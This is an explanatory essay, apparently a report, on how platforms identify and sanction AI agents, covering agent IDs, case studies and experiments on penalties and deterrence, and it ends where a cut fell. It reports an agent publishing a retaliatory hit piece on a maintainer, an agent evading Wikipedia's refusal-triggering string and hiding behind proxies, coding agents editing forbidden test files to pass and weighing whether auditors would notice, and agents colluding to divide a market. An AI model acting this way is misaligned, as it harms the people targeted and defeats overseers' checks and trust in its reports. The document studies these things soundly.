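In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to aviation, where an identifier picks out one aircraft and leads to information about every aircraft of its type. An agent's ID could lead to its safety certifications or to the person to contact when it malfunctions. Chan and colleagues think IDs are most warranted where agents can have a large effect, for example by spending money or contacting people.

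With an ID of this kind, the shop could stop the one session that is submitting hundreds of forms without blocking the developer's other customers. But banning a session does little if the user can start a new one in seconds, so the ID has to be traceable to a person or company that exists beyond the session.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) makes that link explicit. Its scheme builds on OpenID Connect, the protocol behind many "sign in with" buttons. In OpenID Connect, an identity provider such as Google vouches for a user by issuing a signed token (a small digital certificate). The scheme adds a token that describes the agent and a delegation token in which the user authorises that agent to act within stated limits. The woman's delegation token might allow one named agent to buy one lens on eBay for less than $300 before Friday. South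 and colleagues also want software to translate users' plain-language permissions into precise, auditable rules.

If the agent then tries to buy ten lenses, eBay can see that the order exceeds the delegation, refuse it, and identify both the user and the agent. The tokens would also help to assign blame. If a forbidden purchase is within the limits, the woman asked for it, but a purchase outside them suggests a fault in the agent. The tokens don't show what eBay allows, since a user can only delegate permissions she has, and they don't guarantee that the agent will behave as described.

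### Amazon's identification rule

Amazon told sellers in a notice that all AI agents using its services must "clearly identify themselves as automated systems", comply with a new Agent Policy and stop when Amazon asks them to. The deadline is 4 March 2026, according to PPC Land.

The terms for ordinary customers are more precise. ConductAtlas' *Agent Transparency and Access Requirements* reproduces a version last updated on 5 May 2026, which requires every request to include "Agent/" and the agent's name in the user-agent string. An agent must also answer truthfully if asked whether it is a computer, and may not imitate human typing or complete CAPTCHAs.

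Amazon relies on the user-agent string, which is the easiest signal to fake and would not stop one agent from using another's name. But the rule makes concealment itself a violation, so if Amazon catches an undeclared agent, it doesn't have to show that the agent did anything else wrong. Honest developers can comply by adding a few words to the string, without waiting for an IETF standard.

### Objections to identification

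An agent that identifies itself gives up some anonymity. A person can read a public web page without giving a name, and may want to stay anonymous when software reads it for them. Meunier and Major reply that a key should represent a company or a product, never an individual, and that an agent that doesn't wish to identify itself should use some other protocol. This protects users reasonably well if thousands of them share a developer's key, but it does little for somebody who runs a private agent from a personal domain. Delegation tokens make the problem worse, because their purpose is to connect the agent to a person.

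Anonymous authentication might avoid some of this. These schemes generally let a client prove that it belongs to an approved group without revealing which member it is. The working group allotted a proposal of this type by Eric Rescorla as much time on its July 2026 agenda as the draft by Meunier and Major (IETF, 2026). However, a platform can't easily ban one member of a group if it can't tell the members apart, although a scheme could limit how often each member gets in.

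The other main objection is that if platforms start refusing unsigned traffic, whoever decides which signatures count will control access to much of the web. Small developers, archives and researchers may then lose access. People inside the standards process share this worry. An early *DRAFT Charter* for the working group warned against new "choke points" around the identity of clients other than browsers, and the approved charter more mildly calls for avoiding "architectural bottlenecks". According to minutes published by the IETF (2025), Kevin O'Connor said at a meeting in Montréal in November 2025 that he expected the overall effect on the ecosystem to be negative.

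Defenders of the protocol can answer that it lowers a barrier for small developers, because anyone with a domain can publish a key without asking permission. Dedicated network addresses cost money, and private arrangements with each website are impractical for all but a few partners. Meunier and Major add that their draft gives platforms no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently.

That last assurance is weak, because the draft also lets platforms treat unsigned requests as they like. Developers will bother to sign mainly if signed agents get better treatment, which leaves unsigned ones worse off. The answer about small developers is stronger, but it covers only recognition, and a platform can still turn away an agent it recognises.

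Amazon and Perplexity disagree about whether agents must identify themselves to a platform. Digital Watch's *Perplexity’s Comet hits Amazon’s policy wall* reports that Perplexity calls Amazon's demand gatekeeping and argues that an agent inherits its user's permissions. Amazon compares agents to delivery and travel intermediaries, which say whom they work for. The comparison is fair with regard to disclosure, and a platform that can't identify agents can't sanction them selectively. But Amazon has its own shopping assistant, Rufus, and disclosure makes it easy for Amazon to exclude a competitor's agent. Perplexity's complaint is therefore more convincing as an objection to Amazon's power to refuse agents than as an objection to the requirement that they identify themselves.

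## What can a platform do to an agent that breaks its rules?

A platform can respond to an agent that breaks its rules without banning it. If eBay notices that software is buying camera lenses through a customer's account, it could send a warning, slow the software down or charge a fee before considering closing the account. Some of these responses affect only the agent, while others also hurt its user or the developer's other customers.

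### Responses that leave access in place

The mildest response is a warning, which the platform can put in an error message, show on the page or e-mail to the account holder. A person who gets one by mistake can ignore it. An agent built on a language model can read the warning and change its behavior, which older bots could not do. In *ScrapeBench*, several models broke far fewer rules once the researchers pasted in the text. But a warning on the page reaches the user only if the agent passes it on, and an agent that distrusts website text may ignore it.

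A platform can enforce a rate limit without anyone's cooperation. It counts requests from an account, key or network address and rejects the excess, usually with the standard error code 429 ("too many requests"). This greatly slows a scraper collecting a million listings but doesn't affect an agent buying one lens. A limit on a network address can also block innocent people who share the address with the offender, as colleagues in an office often do.

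A platform can also limit every outside program at once. In mid-2025 Salesforce limited how fast external applications could read data from Slack, its workplace messaging service, and stopped them from storing messages long-term. Claw Times reports that companies' internal assistants and search tools lost the data they depended on. Such a limit is closer to a change of terms than to a sanction, because it affects programs that follow the rules as much as those that break them.

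A challenge pauses the visit until somebody solves a puzzle or types in a code. This stops an unattended agent, but an agent with a user at hand can ask for help. Everyone else who gets the challenge loses a little time, and people with poor eyesight may not get past a visual puzzle.

The platform can also charge for requests. Its server answers with a price and releases the page once the agent's developer or user agrees to pay. Cloudflare sells websites this kind of service for AI crawlers. Banks have dealt with a similar problem. According to CNBC figures that Claw Times cites, JPMorgan received 1.89 billion requests in one month from aggregators, companies that collect customers' bank data for other financial apps. Only 6% of them were tied to active customer transactions. JPMorgan proposed fees that could have cost aggregators up to $300 million a year, and Plaid, one of the aggregators,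 eventually agreed to pay.

A charge discourages wasteful requests without stopping useful ones, and the platform doesn't have to decide which are which. But a small developer or an archive may not be able to afford a price that a large AI company barely notices. A charge is a sanction only if rule-breakers pay more than others; otherwise the platform is selling access.

The least honest of these responses is to send a suspected bot decoy pages that look real but are worthless, such as machine-written text with links to more machine-written text. The bot wastes time and computing power on them, and its developer may not realise that the platform has detected it. But if the bot is answering a user's question, the user may get a false answer and repeat it to others. A person whom the platform mistakes for a bot could see wrong prices and not know to complain. The platform can reduce this risk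 by putting the decoys behind links that people can't see, though blind users' screen readers might still find them.

### Responses that take access away

A platform can withdraw one privilege and leave the rest. For example, eBay could let an account browse and send messages but not place orders. The woman who wanted the lens would then be unable to place orders herself, unless eBay could tell her clicks from the agent's.

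Revoking an agent's access token is often more precise than suspending the user's account. Many services use a protocol called OAuth, in which a user signs in and the service issues a token, a string of characters that lets outside software act on the user's account without the password. Revoking the token disconnects the software but leaves the account intact, while suspending the account cuts the user off from everything attached to it, possibly including messages, purchases and a paid subscription.

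A platform can block a developer by refusing every request that carries the developer's key or signature or comes from its network addresses. This puts pressure on the developer, who is best able to change how the agent behaves, but it also cuts off users who followed the rules. In October 2025, Meta changed the terms of WhatsApp's interface for businesses to ban general-purpose chatbots from January 2026. The ban applied to a whole category of developers and shut out assistants from OpenAI and Perplexity. Meta said that it had designed the interface for businesses to talk to their customers and that chatbots strained it. Claw Times notes that the ban left Meta's own assistant as the only general-purpose one on WhatsApp, and that regulators in the EU, Italy and Brazil opened antitrust investigations.

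The harshest response is a block that many sites share. Cloudflare's measures against Perplexity came close to this because they covered many websites at once. A developer blocked by mistake at one shop can take its customers to another, but if the mistaken block is shared, it may have no other shop to use until whoever runs the blocklist corrects the error.

### Google and the users of OpenClaw

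In February 2026 Google went straight to suspending paying users of Antigravity, its AI coding platform, who had used OAuth tokens to connect their accounts to OpenClaw. OpenClaw is an open-source program that runs AI agents on a user's own computer. The connection let these agents use Google's Gemini models at a subsidised price, according to Digital Watch's *OpenClaw users face account suspensions under Google AI rules*.

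A user in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, a thread on Google's forum, quoted Antigravity's terms as forbidding "using the Service in connection with products not provided by us". A critic quoted in Analytics Insight's *Google Takes Action Against Antigravity Users Amid OpenClaw Concerns* objected that the terms didn't explicitly ban OpenClaw. Another copy of the terms quoted on the forum does give OpenClaw as an example, so either the critic missed it or Google added it later. The general clause seems to cover OpenClaw anyway, but a customer could easily have overlooked the clause.

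The lockouts began around 12 to 14 February, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). In *$250/mo Ultra Subscriber Banned Without Warning*, a customer on Google's most expensive plan wrote that he got no warning or grace period, only a notice that Google had disabled the service for a violation of its terms. Varun Mohan, an engineer at Google DeepMind, defended the decision on X, writing that "malicious usage" had badly degraded the service for others and that Google had needed to stop it quickly. In the same post, which VentureBeat quotes, he conceded that some of these users hadn't known about the rule and promised them a way to regain access. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that Google did not mean the ban to be permanent.

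Google told at least one customer after three weeks that it could not restore his access, according to his post in *Account Restricted Without WARNING*, where he said he would probably move to a competitor's coding tool. Another user asked for help in *Issue with Antigravity Account Suspension due to OpenClaw/OAuth usage* after disconnecting OpenClaw and deleting its files, and promised to use only official tools. A third said in the "Without WARNING" thread that Google had banned him for an extension that only tracked his usage quota. Nobody has verified his explanation, but if he is right, Google also banned people who weren't running agents through Antigravity.

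The agents themselves lost very little, since OpenClaw can run on other companies' models. Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, called the bans "pretty draconian" and said he would remove support for Antigravity. He said that Anthropic, by contrast, contacts him when there is a problem. The critic in Analytics Insight suggested that Google reject the forbidden connection with an error message, as Anthropic does. That would have stopped the drain on Google's servers, told users about the rule, and let them keep the service they paid for. Google may have had a technical reason not to do this, but it hasn't given one.

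Claw Times points out that Steinberger had joined OpenAI that same month, so Google was cutting off a tool with ties to a rival. The rivalry probably wasn't the only motive, because Google also locked out users of OpenCode, a different tool. Google had an ordinary commercial reason to act against any program that used up discounted model time.

### The matplotlib maintainer

Matplotlib is a free library for drawing graphs in the programming language Python, with about 130 million downloads a month. In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun sent the project a pull request, a proposed code change, that was supposed to make some operations 36% faster. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, closed the pull request. He described this on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*.

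The agent had broken two of Matplotlib's rules. Any new code required a human in the loop who could show that they understood the change, and this task was reserved for beginners. Shambaugh had found the possible improvement himself, and he spent longer describing it than making the change would have taken, so that a new programmer could learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth making.

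Refusing one contribution is a very mild response, and the agent reacted out of proportion to it. The agent looked through Shambaugh's past work, wrote a blog post that accused him of prejudice and insecurity, and linked to the post from the closed request. *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), the agent's log of the episode, has a section called "Counterattack" and lists "Fight back" among the lessons learned. Shambaugh replied that such an attack would normally lead to an immediate ban, but he would hold off to see what happened. He added that whoever deployed an agent was responsible for its conduct.

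The agent then published an apology, *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned* (Rathbun, 2026), in which it called its response "personal and unfair" and promised to read projects' policies before contributing. The original attack stayed online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the internet comments he saw took the agent's side.

The agent's operator, who had set it up, came forward anonymously six days after the attack. In a statement reproduced on The Shamblog, the operator described the agent as a "social experiment" and denied ordering or reviewing the post. The operator usually told the agent to answer comments without asking, and responded to complaints about the attack only by telling it to "act more professional". The operator also shared the agent's personality file, which included an instruction not to "stand down" when it was right.

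Nobody can verify the statement. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without the operator's direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. He bases the first figure partly on the agent's activity, which ran for 59 hours without a real break and included long posts that appeared faster than a person could have researched and written them.

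A harsher sanction would probably have affected only the account. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several providers so that no single company saw everything the agent did. OpenClaw is open source, so matplotlib had no developer it could threaten to block. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub, which hosts the project's code, to preserve the account as a public record. The account soon became inactive, though it is unclear if the operator or GitHub was responsible.

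Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* now explicitly bars agents from opening issues, submitting code or commenting (as of June 2026). The project aims its sanctions at the people behind the agents, whom it may ban or report to GitHub if their irresponsible use of AI harms the project.

Blocking agents can also have unintended effects. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI agents, and when the technology magazine *Ars Technica* covered the dispute, it attributed quotations to him that he had never written. The magazine later admitted that AI had fabricated them. Shambaugh guesses that a chatbot couldn't open his page and invented plausible quotations instead.

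### The Wikipedia editor

Wikipedia's volunteers imposed several sanctions in turn on an account called TomWikiAssist. In the first week of March 2026 the account created articles on subjects such as Long Bets, a site for public wagers about the future. According to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, volunteers recognised the style of a language model and flagged the articles on 6 March. When asked, the agent said it ran on Anthropic's Claude through OpenClaw, and it added a disclosure to its user page.

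An editor then tried to stop the agent by posting a string of characters that triggers a safety refusal in systems built on Claude. The agent stopped responding. Such a string is aimed only at the agent and doesn't affect human readers directly, although it would presumably also stop a reader's own Claude-based assistant that opened the same page.

ForkLog reports that Ilyas Lebleu, who edits Wikipedia as Chaotic Enby, blocked the agent's account for breaking the rule against unregistered bots. The agent had also broken a guideline against using language models to generate new articles from scratch. According to Gizmodo, the block was indefinite and came before Wikipedia tightened its rules on AI, so the tighter rules can't have been the reason for it.

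Blocked editors can normally still write on their own talk page, where other users leave them messages. When Lebleu returned a few days later and asked what the agent was for, it answered at length and named the man it said was its operator. Another editor posted the string again, but this time it didn't work. The editor later found evidence in the agent's public code that somebody had changed the code between the two attempts. The agent wrote a formal complaint on the talk page, alleging that the editor had insulted it with the word "clanker" and that the string was harassment. Wikipedia then took away its right to edit the talk page too.

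The agent moved its complaints to a blog and to Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. It accepted the block, writing that it had edited at scale without filing for approval and that the result was "Fair", but it objected to the questioning afterwards. Malwarebytes' *Wikipedia's AI agent row likely just the beginning of the bot-ocalypse* (2026) reports that Bryan Jacobs, the chief technology officer of a financial modelling company, had told the agent to contribute to articles it found interesting. Particle.news' *Wikipedia Blocks AI Agent as Editors Enforce New Ban on LLM-Written Text* reports that Jacobs confirmed he ran the agent and said he might have suggested that it write about the episode. The blog posts are therefore poor evidence of how an agent reacts to a ban when nobody prompts it.

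Wikipedia's editors also had trouble deciding what to do about the operator. Wikipedia strictly forbids revealing users' real identities, and the agent had volunteered a full name that might have been false. The block stopped the editing, but the operator lost only an experimental account, and Wikipedia had little else to take away.

On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind. The Wikipedian writes that the agent used residential proxies, which route traffic through home internet connections to hide its origin, and that it ignored warnings until editors blocked it. English Wikipedia adopted its stricter rule the next day. The new rule also restricts using language models to write text for existing articles, whereas the old guideline covered only new ones. Editors may still use a model to suggest refinements to their own writing if they review the result, according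 to Reporters' Lab's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*.

### Usenet and e-mail

Wikipedia's block did not keep TomWikiAssist off GitHub or Moltbook. Internet administrators have tried to solve this kind of problem before by excluding an offender from many servers at once.

Usenet is a discussion system in which many independent servers copy messages to one another. An administrator can send a "cancel", which asks other servers to delete a particular post. In a Usenet Death Penalty, volunteers sent cancels for everything that came from one internet provider. CNN's *SPAMMING LEADS TO UUNET 'DEATH PENALTY'* (1997) describes how a loose coalition of administrators imposed this penalty on UUNET, a major provider, on 1 August 1997. They accused UUNET of failing to control spam from its dial-up accounts and cancelled all posts from those accounts, including posts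 by customers who had never sent spam.

UUNET (1997) told its customers on 6 August that it had toughened its policy against spam. The coalition lifted the penalty at about the same time, citing a "dramatic decrease" in spam. The coalition's spokesman, quoted in *Vigilantes Grant UUNET Stay of Execution* (1997), gave UUNET only part of the credit for the decrease, and also mentioned restraint by users, cancellation and filtering by other sites, and spammers who had moved to other providers. So the penalty seems to have changed UUNET's policy, but some of the spam probably came from other providers afterwards.

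Advocates called for the same penalty against the provider @Home in January 2000. According to Internet News' *Usenet Death Penalty Called for @Home*, posts by every @Home user would have vanished from tens of thousands of servers but stayed visible on those of EarthLink and America Online, which ignored cancel messages. The advocates admitted that @Home might need expensive new hardware to close the loophole spammers were using. A provider in that position can't quickly escape the penalty by behaving better, and its customers suffer in the meantime.

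E-mail blocklists work in a similar way but leave the final decision to each recipient. The operator of a list publishes the network addresses of servers that have sent spam. When a message arrives, the receiving server looks up the sending server's address and can reject the message if the address is listed. These lists are still part of ordinary spam filtering. Many businesses can send mail through one server, so a single spammer may get all of them listed. This gives providers a good reason to disconnect a spammer before other customers' mail starts to bounce.

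A shared blocklist of agents' network addresses would lead to the same mistakes, because agents from many developers run on the same cloud services. Listing the developers' signing keys would be more precise. But the penalty worked on UUNET because the company had paying customers to protect and could close a spammer's account. An open-source program like OpenClaw has no company in that position.

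## When does the threat of exclusion deter?

The threat of exclusion deters when whoever decides whether to break a rule expects to lose more than she gains. Take the woman whose agent buys camera lenses on eBay, and assume for now that she knows the rule and makes the decision herself. Let g be her gain from a forbidden purchase, p the probability that eBay catches it, and L what exclusion would cost her. The expected penalty is pL, so the threat deters her if

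g ≤ pL.

L depends on how much she would have used eBay in future. Suppose that access is worth v to her each month, over and above what she would get from the next best site. A benefit one month away is worth only a fraction δ of the same benefit today, partly because she is impatient and partly because she may stop using eBay anyway. If eBay excludes her permanently from next month, she loses

δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ).

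With v = $10 and δ = 0.99, that comes to $990. If eBay catches a fifth of forbidden purchases (p = 0.2), the expected penalty is $198, so a gain of $50 isn't worth the risk. The same condition applies if she plans to break the rule every month until eBay catches her. That plan is worth about $288, while obeying is worth $1,000. But a casual customer with δ = 0.9 has only $90 to lose, so the expected penalty is $18, which is too little to deter her from a $50 gain.

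The economics of punishment goes back to Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968. *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)* (Fleury, 2019) explains that, for Becker, both crime and fighting it are costly. Society therefore does best to tolerate some crime, and to set the punishment and the probability of conviction with both costs in mind. A platform has the same problem, because challenging every visitor could catch more agents but would annoy its human customers.

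A platform that catches few offenders can't always make up for it with harsher punishment. Halving p, the probability that an offender is excluded, and doubling L, the loss from exclusion, leaves the expected penalty unchanged, but L can't exceed what access to the platform is worth. Mistaken exclusions weaken the threat further. If eBay also excludes innocent users with probability f, then obeying the rule is risky too, and exclusion deters only when the gain from breaking the rule, g, satisfies g ≤ (p − f)L.

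### Returning under a new name

The $990 figure assumes that the woman can't come back. If she can immediately open a new account at a cost of c, L falls to c or $990, whichever is smaller. Escaping a bad record this way is known as *whitewashing*. If a new e-mail address and phone number cost her $5, the expected penalty drops from $198 to $1, and the forbidden purchase is well worth making.

Better detection wouldn't deter her, because even if eBay caught every violation, she would lose only $5 each time. With p = 0.2, a new account has to cost at least $250 for the threat to work again. That falls to $200 if eBay also cancels the orders it catches, because she then keeps her $50 only four times out of five.

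Making new names harder to get also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) works out how much of this harm a community can avoid. In its model, players meet in random pairs each period. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the victim loses 1. Players can look up each other's history under their current names. After each period, a fraction α of the players leave and the same number of newcomers replace them.

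If nobody can change names, players can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous period, which makes cheating unprofitable. But a player who can freely change names can cheat, take a new name and receive the cooperation given to newcomers. Everyone could deter this by agreeing to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating. In theory, that threat deters perfectly, but one malicious player, or one person who hits the wrong key, would end all cooperation.

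A more robust solution is to let veterans cheat newcomers some of the time. Newcomers put up with this until they become veterans themselves. A veteran who cheats when it isn't allowed has to come back as a newcomer and be cheated again, which deters such cheating.

The average payoff is then 1 − α/(2 − α) per period, compared with 1 under full cooperation. If a tenth of the players leave each period (α = 0.1), the average is about 0.95. This small loss falls mainly on players who stay only briefly. By Friedman and Resnick's formula, veterans would have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of periods, and a player who stayed for one period would have an average payoff slightly below zero.

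Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium does significantly better than distrusting newcomers when the population is large and people make occasional mistakes. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies from which nobody gains by deviating alone.) Distrust of newcomers is therefore a consequence of letting people change names freely, and a community can't simply drop it. On eBay, one of their examples, a seller might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear but ship to an established buyer immediately, and new sellers might have to accept lower prices.

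### Many names at once

A whitewasher uses one name after another, but someone can also use many names at once. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) describes this problem in peer-to-peer systems, in which strangers' computers share work such as storing files. These systems often rely on redundancy, for instance by keeping a file on three machines in case one misbehaves. If one machine poses as all three, its owner controls every copy.

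If a shopping site limits each account to 30 searches a minute, an operator with a hundred accounts can run 3,000. The accounts can also leave one another good reviews. If the platform links a violation to only one account and closes that account, the operator can move its work to the other 99, so L is close to zero.

Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about "resource parity and coordination". For example, a system might require every identity to solve a hard puzzle at the same moment, so that one computer could solve the puzzle for only one identity. This works only if everyone has similar computers and takes the test at the same time. A company with a data centre could pass it thousands of times.

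*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that certification requires the authority to give each participant exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no way of ensuring this. eBay is a central authority for its own accounts, so Douceur's result doesn't rule out a solution there. But eBay still has to find out whether two accounts belong to the same person, which usually means asking for something hard to duplicate, such as a bank card or a passport.

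### Fees, deposits, probation and permanent names

The simplest way to raise c is to charge for accounts. In the eBay example, a $250 fee would restore deterrence but also turn away anyone who wanted to buy just one lens. Friedman and Resnick add that no single fee suits everybody. If money matters a hundredth as much to rich players as to poor ones, a fee that deters the rich is far too high for the poor. Charging AI agents for each request has the same drawback.

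A deposit costs honest users less than a fee because they get it back. At the discount rate above, tying up $250 for ten months costs the woman about $24, whereas a fee would cost her the whole $250. But someone has to decide when a user forfeits the deposit. Friedman and Resnick preferred fees partly for this reason, since internet users often distrusted central authorities. eBay already judges violations, so it could run such a scheme. However, a platform that keeps forfeited deposits profits from finding violations, so it would be better if the money went to someone else.

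Under probation, a new account has restricted access for a while. This raises c slowly. Even if a new account were completely useless during probation, the period would have to last 29 months to cost her $250. Friedman and Resnick also found that schemes in which newcomers start with low stakes waste more than schemes that transfer value from newcomers to veterans, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up. Probation's more important advantage here is that it lowers g. If new accounts can place only small orders, a whitewasher gains little from each new name, and most honest buyers can still make the purchase they came for.

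A platform can also admit only agents that act for a verified person or company, perhaps using the agent IDs and delegation tokens that researchers have proposed. A banned user would then need somebody else's identity to return, but users would lose privacy. Friedman and Resnick give the example of online support groups for people with AIDS, who may not want anyone they know to learn of their condition.

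Their own solution is a "once-in-a-lifetime" identifier, a pseudonym that its owner can't replace. They explain it with envelopes and carbon paper:

1. The woman writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper, and signs the outside with her real name.
2. An intermediary checks her signature and makes sure that she hasn't already had a pseudonym for this site.
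3. The intermediary signs the outside of the envelope without opening it, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter.
4. She takes out the letter and shows it to the site as proof that the pseudonym is her only one.

The intermediary knows that she has a pseudonym but not which one, and the site knows the pseudonym but not her name. Cryptographic "blind signatures" can achieve the same separation electronically. She should wait before using the pseudonym, because otherwise the intermediary could match the newest name on the site to the most recent applicant.

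If each person can have only one identifier, people who behave well pay nothing and newcomers get full trust from the start. This is better than the other remedies in principle, but it needs infrastructure that can check real identities, and people could still borrow identities from friends. It is also harsh on anyone a platform bans by mistake, because they can't start again. For AI agents, the identifier would have to belong to the user or the developer. An operator can copy software as often as it likes, so giving each copy its own identifier would let a banned operator start again.

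### Who gains and who loses

So far the woman has made the decision, taken the gain and borne the loss. With AI agents, different parties often do these things. When Google suspended Antigravity customers for connecting OpenClaw, for example, the customers bore the loss. A developer whose agent ignores a platform's terms suffers from such suspensions only if enough customers notice and stop using the agent.

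A threat against the developer can be much stronger, because the platform has the violations of all the developer's agents to catch. Suppose a platform catches only one forbidden purchase in 1,000, but 10,000 of a developer's agents make one each. The platform will catch about ten and is almost certain to catch at least one. If it can trace that purchase to the developer and exclude all of the developer's agents, the developer could lose its whole business on the platform. The threat of exclusion should therefore deter an established company better than it deters most individual users. It also gives a company that intends to break the rules a good reason not to let its agents identify themselves.

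Sometimes nobody has much to lose, as with the agents that bothered matplotlib and Wikipedia, which their operators had set up as experiments.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, observes that it is unclear how the usual penalties could deter AI agents themselves, because they don't by default value money or personal freedom and may not be sensitive to reputation either. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) adds that most deployed systems have no lasting preferences about themselves, and that a call to a language model often leaves no memory behind unless a developer arranges for it. An agent that buys one lens and then stops won't be trading next month, so δ = 0 in the formula and L is zero as well.

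*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that incentives can work on an agent without feelings, as long as it behaves in ways that tend to bring about its goal. Such an agent might avoid a ban that would stop it from finishing its task. But a ban that arrives after the task is finished doesn't interfere with that goal.

Developers could try to give agents something of their own to lose, but both Kolt and *Accountability Asymmetry* advise against it. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its user, and one that valued its own continued operation might resist being shut down or hide its defects. Instructing the agent to protect the user's account seems safer. The agent would then weigh the user's L in its decisions without gaining an interest in its own survival. However, it could still protect the account by hiding a violation instead of avoiding one.

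### Do stated penalties change what agents do?

Telling a language model about a penalty can make it break a rule more often. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose a supplier of toner cartridges. A state regulation required the supplier to have an environmental certificate. The cheapest supplier with the certificate charged $5,200 and the cheapest without it charged $2,800, so breaking the rule saved $2,400.

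Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the rule and the penalty. The small fine was $2,400, and the prompt said that getting caught was "unlikely but possible". The large fine was $7,200, with detection "likely". They put the expected cost of these at roughly $480 and $5,760, so a purely calculating buyer would break the rule under the small fine and obey it under the large one. These are the shares of trials in which five of the models chose a certified supplier:

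| Model | Rule "requires" certificate, no fine | Same rule, small fine | Regulation only mentioned, no fine | Same mention, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 71% | 20% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 100% | 93% | 93% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100% | 100% | 81% | 50% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% | 8% |

With the mandatory wording and the large fine, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%. So it weighed whether to comply only when a penalty was mentioned, and otherwise simply obeyed. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after a fine was introduced, because they treated the fine as a price.

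The paper's introduction overstates the result when it says that penalty information substantially lowers compliance in all the models. With the mandatory wording, five of the twelve models stayed at 100% compliance under the small fine, and some of the smaller drops are within the margin of error (25 trials per combination). Models told about the small fine were also told that detection was unlikely, so either piece of information could have caused the drop. The fine also fell on the agent's employer, which is different from excluding the agent from a website.

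Still, the result should worry a platform with weak detection. A rule that says "agents may not buy here" gives the agent little to weigh, but adding that violators seldom have to do more than register again would encourage some models to buy anyway. News of enforcement had the opposite effect. When the prompt said that another company had been fined, Grok's compliance under the small fine rose from 8% to 92%. A user in a hurry could undo much of this. When the regulation was only mentioned and the fine was small, citing a deadline cut every model's compliance to 9% or less.

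Studies of human offenders suggest that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) tested a version of this idea on coding agents. They gave five models 20 small programming tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. An agent could pass all the tests only by editing the test file, which the instructions forbade, or by writing code that broke the specification. In half of the 600 runs, the agent read that a human auditor would review every change.

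The notice had no statistically significant effect overall after correction for multiple tests. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated in 97% of runs without it and 75% with it, while the rates for DeepSeek and Qwen hardly changed. Two Claude models never cheated, so the notice could not lower their rates. In a later exploratory test, the notice cut cheating by Kimi K3 from 57 of 60 runs to 26, but Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated in every run with or without it. The notice mentioned an audit but no punishment, so it raised p but left the agent to guess L.

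Some runs also included a threat to shut the agent down, meant as pressure to succeed and not as a punishment for cheating. The three models that cheated in the original test did so at about the same rate with the threat (67%) as without any pressure (68%). That fits the view that these models don't put much weight on their own survival. Asking a model how it would behave is also not enough to predict whether it will cheat. GPT-5.6 rejected the shortcut in all 200 hypothetical dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, then cheated in 103 of its 120 coding runs.

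In 35% of the 467 runs in which an agent cheated, it considered whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. If agents respond to a threat by hiding violations better, the probability of detection, p, falls and the threat deters less.

Penalties that agents experience may work better than penalties they only read about. In *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language-model agents ran competing firms that could collude by dividing up the market. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs when no rule prohibited it. A written prohibition brought no reliable improvement, but a system that detected signs of collusion and imposed sanctions cut the figure to 5.6%. The agents were pursuing profit, which may be why the sanctions worked.

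Another experiment found no benefit from punishment among language-model agents. It used a public goods game, in which players decide how many tokens to put into a common pot that benefits everyone. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that letting people punish one another raises their final-round contributions by about twelve tokens, but that the agents' contributions fell slightly, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens depending on model size. The punishment came from other players rather than from an authority with a published rule, which might explain some of the difference between the two experiments.

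The most effective measure in Ozer and Nti's experiments was an instruction rather than a threat. They told the agent that the specification took priority over any test that contradicted it, and that it should leave such a test failing and report the conflict. With this instruction, none of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs. This test was also exploratory, and the instruction came from the person who had set the task, who could make honest failure acceptable. eBay can state its rule just as clearly, but the agent's task comes from the woman, who still wants her lens.

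## May a platform shut out an agent that acts for a user?

The threat of exclusion deters only if the platform can carry it out. In the United States, a platform can usually block an AI agent without asking anyone's permission. If the block fails, the platform may want a court to order the agent's developer to stay away. Amazon has sought such an order against Perplexity since November 2025. It won one in March 2026 but lost it on 4 August. According to Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* (2026), the August ruling was the first appellate decision on how computer-access laws apply to AI agents.

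### Amazon v. Perplexity

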